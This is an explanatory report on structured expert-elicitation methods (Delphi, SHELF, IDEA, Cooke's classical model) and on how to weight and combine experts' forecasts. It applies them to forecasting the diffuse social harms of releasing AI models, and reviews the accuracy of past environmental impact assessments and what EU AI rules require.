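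The experts have to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after seeing the evidence and their private answers and hearing the discussion, even if their personal beliefs still differ. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides*, which describes a panel of seven experts that used guidance from the European Food Safety Authority, stresses that the agreed judgment is not an average or a compromise.

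In an invented example, three experts estimate what share of people who use a companion chatbot every day will see their friends less after a year. A sociologist says 2%, a survey researcher says 3% and a psychiatrist says 13%, so the average is 6%. During the discussion, it turns out that the psychiatrist is thinking of patients, most of whom were already struggling, and that the surveys miss many isolated people, who rarely answer the phone. An impartial observer might then judge 3% to 5% most likely, but leave a one-in-ten chance that the answer is above 10%. This estimate is more useful than the average because it takes account of why the experts disagreed.

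The private judgments protect against anchoring and dominance at the start, and a good facilitator can draw out facts that only one person knows. Imagining an observer may also make it easier to agree, because nobody has to admit being wrong. But a forceful professor can still take over the discussion, and if all the experts have the same blind spot, the observer they imagine will probably have it too.

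Agreement can also hide uncertainty. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods may produce distributions that are too narrow. A company could reduce this problem by giving the people who decide on the release all the private distributions as well as the agreed one. Those people should know, for example, if six experts expect little harm and one expects a lot. Soares and colleagues also point out that SHELF has no explicit step for checking the quality of the experts' judgments.

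SHELF also takes more organising than a questionnaire. It works best in person and needs an experienced facilitator, and the European Food Safety Authority recommends no more than six to eight experts. The extra work may be worthwhile when some early evidence needs careful interpretation. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which doctors saw short-term survival figures for patients with a blood cancer given a new treatment, and estimated how many would survive longer. A company with three months of data on heavy chatbot users would face a similar problem.

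### IDEA and its four questions

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts study the question and answer it privately. They then see each other's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator's help. Afterwards, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, often by averaging them.

The discussion lets experts share what they know and check whether they understand the question the same way. Because the second estimate is private, an expert can hear a dominant colleague's view and still disregard it. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* used IDEA to predict whether social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, and it notes that experts don't have to reach a consensus.

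To estimate a quantity, each expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first makes experts less likely to settle on a best guess and then add a little on either side. People were also less overconfident when they stated their own level of confidence and the organisers adjusted the ranges afterwards, according to research cited in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*.

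The adjustment makes the ranges comparable. If an expert's best guess is *b*, the lowest value is *l*, the highest is *u* and the stated confidence is *c* percent, the 80% range runs from

*b* − (*b* − *l*) × 80/*c* to *b* + (*u* − *b*) × 80/*c*.

Suppose an economist's best guess is that 60,000 jobs will disappear, and she is 60% confident that the number will fall between 40,000 and 100,000. To turn this into an 80% range, the organisers increase the distance from the best guess to each end by a third, which gives a range of about 33,000 to 113,000. This is only a rough rule, and if the economist's beliefs followed a bell curve, the range would be too narrow, because each distance should grow by about 52%. The organisers therefore show experts their adjusted ranges and let them make corrections in the second round.

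### Five weeks on the Great Barrier Reef

The best-documented test of IDEA in this literature took place in Australia in 2016. Researchers invited 305 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature, the flow of a river and the number of coral-eating starfish. Seventy-six people answered the first round, and the researchers randomly divided them into eight groups. Almost everything happened by email:

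| Date in 2016 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Introductory phone conference; questions go out |
| 18 March | Groups receive each other's anonymous estimates and comments |
| 18–29 March | Groups discuss them by email through a facilitator |
| 30 March–4 April | Participants submit second estimates |

Fifty-eight people took part in the second round, and 45 of them changed at least one estimate. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals when checked against the later measurements. Second-round estimates were also better than first-round ones, for both individuals and groups.

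Some of the improvement came from clearing up simple mistakes. For one question, participants estimated the average number of starfish that divers would count during each two-minute tow behind a boat at a particular reef. The true figure was 0.14. One participant had answered 60, but noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. Another had placed the reef near the wrong town. A panel on call-centre jobs could easily make similar mistakes, for example by confusing jobs lost each year with jobs lost in total.

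Averaging alone would probably have made the groups more accurate than most individuals. All eight groups had a discussion, so the test cannot separate the benefit of discussing the questions from that of looking at them again. The last measurements arrived about six months after the forecasts. A reef with years of monitoring data is also much easier to forecast than a labour market with a new technology in it.

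Confidence was little better than age or job title as a way to choose participants. Hemming reports in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* that people's ratings of their own expertise correlated only weakly with accuracy, between −0.01 and −0.17. When participants nominated experts, they named 85 men and 37 women, but the split was much more even when they nominated knowledgeable people who were not considered experts. An organiser who relied on recommendations for experts would probably have recruited a less varied panel.

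The researchers never scored the question about stranded turtles because officials unexpectedly changed how they collected and reported the data within a few months. A five-year forecast of loneliness leaves more time for such a change, so it needs a backup data source.

### Forecasters who question the experts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted IDEA in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate how much harm criminals could do with AI models. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and have mostly tested the method on cyberattacks.

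In one procedure, researchers break an attack into parts that experts can estimate separately: how many attackers there are, how often each tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The researchers first estimate these figures for a world without AI models. Then they choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty from an existing benchmark and ask experts how each figure would change if the hardest task a model could reliably do was, say, the third one. A computer simulation combines the answers into a range for the total damage.

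Superforecasters join the discussion to question the experts' reasons. The experts also get a short introduction to good forecasting and some simple calibration exercises. A security specialist may know that small firms rarely monitor their networks at night, while a superforecaster is more likely to ask how often attacks on such firms have succeeded.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether expert review catches bad estimates. They changed three of the twelve probabilities in one model, rewrote the explanations to match, and gave the model to a security expert who knew only that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three changes. The researchers had raised one of the probabilities, the chance that an attacker could run harmful code, from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%.

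This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert who had been warned to look for errors. The false number may also have influenced the expert. When another probability was raised from 70% to 90%, the expert said only that the estimates felt "a little high". A company that shows a panel its own draft forecast should therefore expect the experts to correct large errors only partly.

The mapping from tasks to harm could save time before a release. In the spring, a panel could estimate how models at five levels of ability would affect hiring. When the company finishes testing its new model in the autumn, it could look up the forecast for the nearest level instead of starting from nothing. The experts would still have considerable work to do, since a single risk model can take them up to a month part-time.

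Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market. A cyberattack has an attacker, steps that succeed or fail, and a resulting financial loss, whereas a slow fall in hiring comes from thousands of firms watching each other while workers and customers respond. Organisers could still ask experts to estimate each step separately, as a share of work or jobs rather than a chance of success.

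Splitting a forecast into more steps makes each question easier to answer, but experts may picture different routes to the same harm. One might assume that firms replace their whole phone system at once, and another that they use AI only at night. If the organisers combine one expert's adoption rate with another's estimate of job losses, the result may describe a future that neither expert considers likely. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem in their simulation by taking all the figures for each run from the same expert.

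### Matching the procedure to the harm

The three procedures have different practical demands:

| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Throughout | For the first judgments only | For both sets of estimates, though people may know who is speaking |
| Discussion | Written comments between rounds | Open discussion with a facilitator | Open or written discussion with a facilitator |
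| Output | A summary or average of the final answers, and reasons | One distribution that the group agrees on | An average of the second estimates, and reasons |
| Time | Two or more rounds; three months in the MIT-led study | Preparation and a meeting | About five weeks by email on the reef; faster with a live discussion |
| Cost | Low for each expert, so panels can be large | High for each expert, because of the facilitator and usually travel | Modest by email; higher if the experts estimate many separate steps |

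IDEA is probably the best choice for forecasting a model's effects on entry-level jobs. Labour economists are easy to find in many places, the forecasts can eventually be checked against official statistics, and the people deciding on the release need to see how far the experts disagree. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) recommends it partly because experts can take part remotely on a modest budget. The email version would take longer than the three weeks SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, but an afternoon's video call could cover most of a ten-day email discussion.

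SHELF is better suited to forecasting loneliness or emotional dependence on chatbots, because the evidence is scattered across psychiatry, sociology and the company's own data, and specialists in each field need to ask each other what their figures mean. Soares and colleagues suggest SHELF for health decisions when there is little evidence. They are more cautious about using consensus methods to decide what further research to fund, because these methods may hide disagreements that research could settle. The same caution applies to a panel meant mainly to give early warnings.

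Delphi is useful when a company needs many experts from different places, for example to forecast how AI-generated video will affect trust in the news in thirty countries. Some participants may also need anonymity to answer honestly. A bank's risk manager might admit in an anonymous survey that every bank is buying the same lending model, but would be less likely to say so in front of regulators. The drawback is that a company is unlikely to tell hundreds of people about an unreleased product, though it can still ask them about AI in general.

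If nobody is sure which harms to forecast, the organisers can first ask the experts to propose some. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a study of AI and national security, used a version of IDEA in which 33 people from eight countries suggested issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. The result is a ranked list, which cannot be right or wrong in the way a probability can. A company could use a panel like this once a year to choose its questions, and a smaller panel before each release to answer them.

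Sometimes none of these procedures will narrow the experts' estimates much. Soares and colleagues give the example of infection rates for a new virus, which experts may have too little experience to estimate. The effect of a new kind of AI companion on children's friendships could be similar. If every expert estimates that between almost none and a third of all children will be harmed, the company has at least learned that nobody can credibly assure it that the harm will be small.

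## Weighting and combining experts' answers

Unless the experts agree on one answer, as they do in SHELF, the organisers have a separate estimate from each expert. Most organisers then average these estimates. Different methods of averaging can give very different results, and an average can give some experts more weight than others.

### Why averaging is a choice

Suppose a labour economist is 90% sure that a new model will eliminate between 0% and 1% of customer-service jobs, and a former call-centre manager is 90% sure that it will eliminate between 10% and 11%. If the organisers average the two lower ends and the two upper ends, they get a range of 5% to 6%. This range is as narrow as each expert's own, but both experts think the true figure is very unlikely to be in it. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) uses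 the same numbers to show why this common method is a serious mistake.

The organisers could instead average the probabilities that the two experts give to each possible figure. The combined forecast would give about a 45% chance to a loss of 0–1%, about 45% to a loss of 10–11%, and about 10% to everything else. Its 90% range would run from roughly 0% to 11%, which is much less tidy but shows that the experts disagree.

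Taylor and Meng note that averaging the ends of experts' ranges tends to give a narrower combined forecast than averaging their probabilities, and may improve its calibration. That could help if the experts were too cautious, but most are overconfident. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report how both methods did on questions with known answers in 33 expert panels. In 18 of the panels, averaging the ends did so badly that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have had less than a 5% chance of doing as badly. Averaging the probabilities did that badly in only one panel.

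This matters for IDEA because its organisers usually average the ends of the experts' ranges. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) compared both methods on the forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef. In a typical group, the 90% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time when the ends were averaged and 85% of the time when the probabilities were averaged.

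Averaging best guesses can also go wrong. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but the average of their median estimates was 533. When Cooke and his co-authors instead averaged the experts' probability distributions, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200.

Averaging experts' probabilities for a yes-or-no question may give too moderate a forecast if the experts have different evidence. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* gives the example of two well-calibrated doctors who look at different test results for the same patient and find nothing wrong. If each gives a 90% chance that the patient is healthy, the average is 90%, but together they have more evidence than either has alone. If half of such patients are healthy and the tests are independent, the odds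 that this patient is healthy are 9 × 9 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Similarly, if an economist and a psychiatrist expect a harm for separate reasons, its probability may be higher than the average of their forecasts. If they both base their forecasts on the same three studies, the average is probably about right.

Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds. If one expert gives a harm a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, this method produces about 0.1%, while a plain average produces about 0.5%. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average, because the expert who said 1% may already have considered and rejected the reasons for a very low figure.

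### How the classical model works

The best-known method of performance weighting is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues proposed in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain how it works in *Expert Elicitation*. Experts answer the questions the organisers care about and also a set of calibration questions, usually about ten. For each quantity, an expert gives the three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

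*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* sets out the formulas. If there are *N* calibration questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of true answers that fall in interval *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the share that should, then

*R* = 2*N* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ).

*R* is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they move apart. The accuracy score *C* is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck:

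*C* = P(χ² ≥ *R*),

where χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard approximation for counts in four categories.

Suppose an economist and a sociologist each answer ten calibration questions:

| | Below the 5% figure | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% figure | *R* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Economist | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
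| Sociologist | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

Six of the ten answers fell outside the economist's 90% ranges, which would almost never happen to a calibrated expert. The sociologist's score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall in an interval.

The score also penalizes experts whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. If all ten true answers fall between an expert's 5% and 50% figures, every 90% range contains the true answer, but *C* is only about 0.001. An economist who always expects too many job losses could get this result.

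The model also rewards narrow ranges by measuring how informative they are. For each question, the organisers find the smallest range that covers all the experts' figures and the true answer if they know it, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. If *b*ᵢ is the fraction of this background range that interval *i* takes up, the expert's information score for the question is

*I* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ),

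and the organisers average it over the questions. (For quantities that vary by many orders of magnitude, they can use a logarithmic scale.)

Suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100,000 lost jobs. The sociologist's three figures are 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000, which give an information score of 0.58. The economist's figures are 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, a range half as wide as the sociologist's, and they give a score of 1.16, which is twice as high.

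An expert's weight is

*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* is at least α, and 0 otherwise,

where α is a cut-off. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If these information scores are typical of the two experts, the sociologist's weight is 0.83 × 0.58, or 0.48, and the economist's is about 0.002. She therefore gets less than half a percent of the total, however precise her ranges look. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove her altogether.

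The organisers choose the cut-off by trying different values and keeping the one whose combined forecast scores best on the calibration questions. The chosen cut-off can exclude even fairly good experts if they add nothing to the combined forecast. In 15 of the 33 panels, it left only one expert with any weight.

### Evidence for performance weighting

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions from their own fields. Many of the studies were about subjects such as volcanoes and disease, but a few were closer to social harms, such as food prices after Brexit and political violence. Only 140 of the 530 experts had an accuracy score of at least 0.05.

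One test of performance weighting used 80% of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the other 20% to compare the weighted forecast with an equally weighted one. The test covered every possible split of the questions, which meant 45 splits for a study with ten questions. Performance weighting did better on average in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this strong would be about 2 in 10 million.

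On the held-out questions, performance weighting had a slightly worse average accuracy score than equal weighting (0.43 versus 0.54), but its forecasts had narrower ranges and were considerably more informative.

Cooke and colleagues also compared single-figure forecasts. They report that performance weighting improved on a simple average of the experts' middle estimates by 65%, and that averaging the experts' probabilities with equal weights improved on it by 46%. These percentages mean that the simple average had errors 1.65 and 1.46 times as large, so the two methods reduced a typical error by about 39% and 32%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their probabilities, which a company can do without calibration questions. The 65% may be slightly too high, because the weights came from the same questions as the forecasts.

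An expert might get a high score through luck, or a low one because of tiredness. To test whether chance explained the differences between experts, the researchers randomly shuffled the answers to each question among imaginary experts, so that each one ended up with answers from many different people. They did this 1,000 times for each study. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's scores should look like those of a typical shuffled panel. But if a few experts were consistently good, shuffling would spread their good answers around and leave fewer imaginary experts with high scores.

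In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck may be enough to explain the results in about a fifth of panels, where there would be no real differences between experts for weighting to use. The test is strong evidence that experts differ in how well they answer this kind of question, but it doesn't show that the same people would be best at a different kind.

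### Objections and replies

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, examined whether performance weighting still works on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested them on the removed question. Performance weighting came out ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, describes two later analyses by Lin and Cheng that also removed one question at a time. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but no significant advantage across 40.

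Cooke thinks this kind of test is biased against weighting, and gives the example of a coin. One expert always gives heads an 80% chance, and another always gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one of the tails, the 80% forecast fits the remaining tosses better, so that expert gets four times as much weight as the other. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, which leaves only a 32% chance for the missing tail that the tester checks it against. The same thing happens in reverse when the tester removes a head.

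*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) split the questions in half in 13 studies, set the experts' weights using each half, and tested them on the other. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke later set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. In one of the other seven, a study of surgical procedures, it did worse than equal weighting however they divided the questions.

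Cooke's objection to removing one question at a time is convincing. But much of the favourable evidence comes from the model's inventor and his collaborators, so a test by a group that mostly works on IDEA is useful. Hemming and colleagues applied the model to the reef forecasts. In a typical group, performance weighting made the ranges more informative but did not improve the accuracy score. They call the improvement modest and warn that it is not guaranteed in other cases. They also tested the weights on the same 13 questions used to set them, so the benefit on new questions might be smaller.

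Critics also argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure, according to Hanea, Burgman and colleagues in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) responds to one such critique by pointing to extensive public data on experts' performance that the critics had not used. Those data show differences, but a single panel may have too few questions to measure them well. Cooke calculated that a badly overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, would beat a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten.

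The weights can also change a lot with the choice of questions. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and seven of them received all the weight in some sets and none in others. A company could therefore have good reason to trust the method in general and still be unsure whether it had picked the right expert.

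Clemen also asked whether the model gives experts an incentive to state their honest opinion on each question. It is designed to do so only over a large set of questions. Cooke defends scoring whole sets with an example of two people who forecast rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities from 5% to 95%. It rains exactly as often as the first forecaster states. It never rains when the second gives a probability below 50%, and always rains when the second gives one above 50%. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17. Cooke regards this as a fault of scores like Brier's, but the second forecaster would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. If a company has enough yes-or-no questions, it should look at both kinds of score.

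Elaborate weights can also make forecasts less accurate. In *Combining Forecasts*, Graefe found that a statistical weighting method had 31% more error than a simple average when forecasting US presidential elections. That method was not Cooke's, but an AI company would also have to learn weights from limited past data.

### Calibration questions about a new kind of model

The classical model needs questions with known answers from the experts' own field, but nobody has data on the social effects of an unreleased AI model. General-knowledge questions are no substitute because, according to Colson and Cooke, experts do no better on them than other people, and experts' scores do not predict how well they will answer questions in their field.

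When experts' estimates can't be checked, the experts can be tested on related questions that have known answers, as in a study of the Great Lakes. Researchers wanted to estimate the damage from foreign species that arrived on ships, so they had to ask what fishing and other benefits would be worth if the St. Lawrence Seaway had never opened. Because nobody can observe that, they tested nine experts with 13 questions about the real lakes in 2006, such as how many days people had spent fishing for sport. The answers later appeared in government reports.

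The experts' accuracy scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45, and performance weighting gave all the weight to two experts. Equal weighting produced similar median estimates of the damage, but its ranges were 34% wider on average.

An AI company could use figures about earlier models that have recently become available or will soon be published. These are invented examples:

| Subject | Calibration question |
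|---|---|
| Adoption | What share of large insurance companies will say in next month's official survey that they use AI to answer calls? |
| Keeping the product | What share of firms that bought the company's last voice model cancelled within six months? |
| Employment | How many people under 25 started customer-service jobs in Ohio last quarter, compared with a year earlier? |
| Usage | Of the people who began using a companion chatbot in January, what share still used it every day in June? |

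The company's unpublished figures are especially useful for test questions because experts can't look them up. But somebody outside the company should choose the questions, because the company could otherwise favour ones that optimistic experts are likely to get right. The organisers should also set separate weights for each subject, since an economist who knows little about late-night chatbot use may still be the best person to forecast hiring.

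Hemming and colleagues recommend writing calibration questions about future figures where possible, using the same format as the real questions, and having at least two people who know the field check that the questions are fair. They found it hard to write suitable questions even about a closely monitored reef. They also say it would be useful to know how much calibration questions can differ from the real ones before the scores stop being a good guide.

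A good score on these questions would show that an expert understands recent conditions and knows how sure to be about them, but not that the expert can tell what caused them. An economist might predict hiring in Ohio very well by extending the trend, without knowing how many of the lost jobs were due to AI.

There is also little direct evidence that experts who score well predict the quantities of interest well. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed those quantities in only two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. Most diffuse harms depend on people's behaviour, and Colson and Cooke also cite a warning that nobody may have the expertise to predict outcomes that depend heavily on it.

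Performance weighting could remove the expert the company most needs to hear. Suppose nine experts expect firms to keep adopting voice AI slowly, and one expects rapid adoption once callers stop noticing that they are talking to a machine. The nine will score well on last year's figures, and the tenth will look biased. The cut-off may then give the tenth no weight just before the company releases a model that callers can't distinguish from a person.

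For social harms, weighting the experts' probabilities equally is the safer default. Calibration questions are still worth asking, because an expert whose ranges miss most of last year's figures will probably be overconfident about next year's too. The company could also calculate the performance-weighted forecast and publish both. The choice of weights hardly matters if the two forecasts are close. If they are far apart, the people deciding on the release should know which experts caused the difference.

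### When to show the disagreement

A combined forecast is useful when the experts' ranges mostly overlap and somebody needs a number for a calculation, such as the cost of retraining workers. When the ranges are far apart, the company should show each expert's forecast and reasons.

The economist who expects almost no job losses may assume that firms will keep their staff for difficult calls. The former manager who expects losses of 10% may expect high staff turnover. To help settle the disagreement, the company could ask its trial customers whether they are replacing people who leave. It would have no reason to ask if it saw only an average of about 5%.

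Showing the spread of experts' answers is better than averaging them when the panel is meant to give early warnings or when one expert has nearly all the weight. Hanea and colleagues note that organisers can keep the range of views after a discussion and present it to decision-makers. If the experts disagree about values, averaging their opinions would not resolve the disagreement.

The researchers in the Great Lakes study also asked experts about damage to wildlife watching, but left it out of their estimate of total damage, $138.3 million a year, because the experts were so uncertain. This in effect counted that damage as zero. A company that adds up its experts' forecasts could also count loneliness or loss of trust as zero, so it should list next to the total every harm the panel could not estimate.

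## Impact assessments: what they require and how accurate they have been

An impact assessment would include the expert panel's forecasts and a list of the harms the panel could not estimate. US agencies have had to write such assessments for projects like dams and highways since 1970, and researchers have checked the predictions afterward. Few were clearly wrong, but many were so vague that almost no outcome could have shown them to be wrong.

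### What an impact assessment is

Suppose a company is about to release a model that answers customer-service calls. An impact assessment would predict the model's good and bad effects. A cost-benefit analysis would put a value on those effects and compare the totals. A safety test would show what the model does now, such as whether it reads out other customers' card numbers. An audit would check what people have already done, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised.

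A cost-benefit analysis can fail because of a bad prediction. In the 1970s the US Army Corps of Engineers deepened a shipping channel in Massachusetts. It justified the cost by predicting that deeper tankers would use the channel, so fewer ships could carry the same cargo. But the power station that received most of the deep tankers closed at about the time the work finished, and the number of deep ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25.

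The environmental impact assessment is the oldest large test of this kind of prediction. According to GAO (1977), the US Congress's audit office, federal agencies must disclose and consider environmental impacts before they act, but they can still go ahead with a damaging project. In the decade after this requirement became law, 75 agencies wrote 10,475 impact statements.

### Going back to check

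One team of researchers randomly drew 150 American statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 of the projects to study, including a dam, a nuclear power station and several highways. The 29 statements contained 1,105 predictions. The team searched official records, interviewed people who knew the projects, and rated 239 of the predicted impacts:

| Result | Impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
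| Close to the prediction, or basically as predicted | 69 | 29% |
| Within the range of a vague prediction | 64 | 27% |
| Larger or smaller than predicted | 35 | 15% |
| Inconsistent with the prediction | 15 | 6% |
| Other, such as no clear effect or a disputed one | 56 | 23% |

The interviews revealed only three impacts that nobody had anticipated, two of them minor and beneficial. This supports the idea that people who know a field can usually say what might happen. But fewer than a third of the predictions were accurate in a way that would earn a forecaster a good score.

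*Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, a British audit, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could check 488 of them (56%), and judged 79% of those to be accurate or nearly accurate. So only 44% of all the predictions were both checkable and roughly right. The accuracy of the 377 that couldn't be checked is unknown.

In a 1991 audit of Australian impact assessments, Ralf Buckley found that quantified, testable predictions were 44% accurate on average. They were less accurate when the damage turned out worse than expected. Such underestimates are more worrying than overestimates, because a project that causes less damage than expected rarely needs intervention.

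The three audits defined accuracy differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Their overall results fit the summary by EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand. In *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, EIANZ says that assessors rarely miss an impact completely but often overestimate or underestimate it.

In the American audit, the most accurate predictions were promises to limit damage, probably because the agencies controlled whether they kept them. Predictions about controversial impacts were the least accurate on average. An AI company should expect a similar pattern. It can predict fairly reliably that it will add a reminder to take a break from its chatbot, but much less reliably how many young people will fail to find a first job.

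Predictions about social impacts, which would include effects on loneliness or trust, had the highest average rating of the four main types. But 28 of the 88 social predictions counted as accurate mainly because they were vague, and about as many were close to the truth. A dam's effects are also easier to predict in some ways than an AI model's, because the dam stays in one place and engineers have built many others like it.

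### Why vague predictions survive

A prediction can't be tested if almost any outcome would fit it. An impact statement for a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, said that school enrolment was falling and that the schools had "sufficient capacity to handle additional students" from the new homes. The local school had about 300 pupils at the time and had once had almost 600, so enrolment could have fallen or nearly doubled without proving the statement wrong.

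Another statement, for a housing estate in Virginia near a police firing range, said there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, military police sprayed several houses and yards with a few dozen stray bullets. The *Washington Post* covered the story, and a court intervened. This prediction was much clearer than the one about the school, which made its failure embarrassing. Officials who want to avoid such embarrassment would learn to write vaguer predictions.

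Most of the 1,105 predictions were closer to the school example. Fewer than a quarter contained numbers, and 29% relied on words like "may" and "could". Only one gave a numerical probability, so nobody can measure how well calibrated the rest were.

Missing data also prevent predictions from being checked. The American team found adequate figures for only about half of the impacts it rated. Ahammed (2007), in *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process*, describes monitoring and auditing as two of the weakest parts of environmental assessment worldwide. An agency can't improve its predictions if it never measures the effects of its projects. The people who write an AI company's assessment should therefore decide before the release who will collect data on the model's effects and who will pay for it.

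Vague predictions are defensible. The American auditors argued that Congress had wanted agencies to think about consequences and open their plans to criticism, rather than to produce numbers for researchers to test. By that standard the school prediction was sensible, because the planners only needed to know whether there would be room for the children.

This is a good argument against demanding a precise figure for everything, but the planners could have made the prediction testable by adding a clause such as "and enrolment will stay below 500 until 1985". An AI company that says the labour market can absorb any displaced call-centre workers could similarly predict what share of them will find comparable work within a year.

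Even accurate predictions may not affect the decision. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) say environmental assessment is usually seen as a planning tool that forces people to look hard at a project's effects, but they also report the criticism that this view ignores politics. In an extreme case that long predates environmental law, the US government surveyed routes for a railway to the Pacific in 1853 and 1854. Jefferson Davis, who ran the surveys as secretary of war, argued for the southernmost route, which would have brought the most money to the southern states. The final volumes came out in 1860, and Abraham Lincoln then chose a route that the surveyors had not examined. An AI company that runs its own assessment could also put someone with a stake in the answer in charge and finish too late to affect the decision.

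### What the rules on AI require

As of late 2026, none of the main rules on AI clearly requires a company to forecast a model's diffuse harms before releasing it. Of the rules that affect release decisions, the European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring this.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Companies can meet those duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), whose safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, according to the experts who led its drafting (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). It had 29 signatories in February 2026, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

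Signatories must carry out a full assessment of "systemic risks" before they put a model on the EU market, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They always have to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The last of these could include some diffuse harms, such as a chatbot that slightly shifts the opinions of millions of voters. But it covers "strategic" distortion aimed at large populations or powerful people, so a chatbot that wasn't designed to influence anyone may not count.

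Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, using a list of examples that includes risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. So a company has to consider loneliness and lost jobs at least briefly. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If a rival's slightly weaker model would eliminate nearly as many call-centre jobs, a company could argue that those losses don't qualify.

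Expert panels appear once in the code, among eight examples of ways to gather information about a risk. Other examples include forecasting general trends and surveying the public. A company must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it can write "moderate" or "unlikely" instead of a number. European regulators could therefore receive the same kind of untestable predictions that American agencies wrote in the 1970s.

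Other parts of the code would suit an expert panel well. Companies have to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk they have defined, and they can use probability distributions and combined forecasts. When they set safety margins, they must consider the limits of their assessments, and the code gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as an example. A company that had scored its earlier forecasts would have evidence of that accuracy. Companies also have to tell the EU's AI Office whether outside advice informed the decision to release.

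The AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment", but mostly from organisations that use AI. Under *Article 27* (AI Act Service Desk), public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance must assess certain high-risk systems before first using them. They must describe who is likely to be affected and what could go wrong. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the start date for these high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

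These assessments will probably catch some harms that a test of the model would miss, because they look at how an organisation will use it. But each assessment covers only one organisation. If every bank in a country buys the same lending model, each bank will assess the effect on its own applicants, and none has to consider whether a rejected applicant could get a loan elsewhere.

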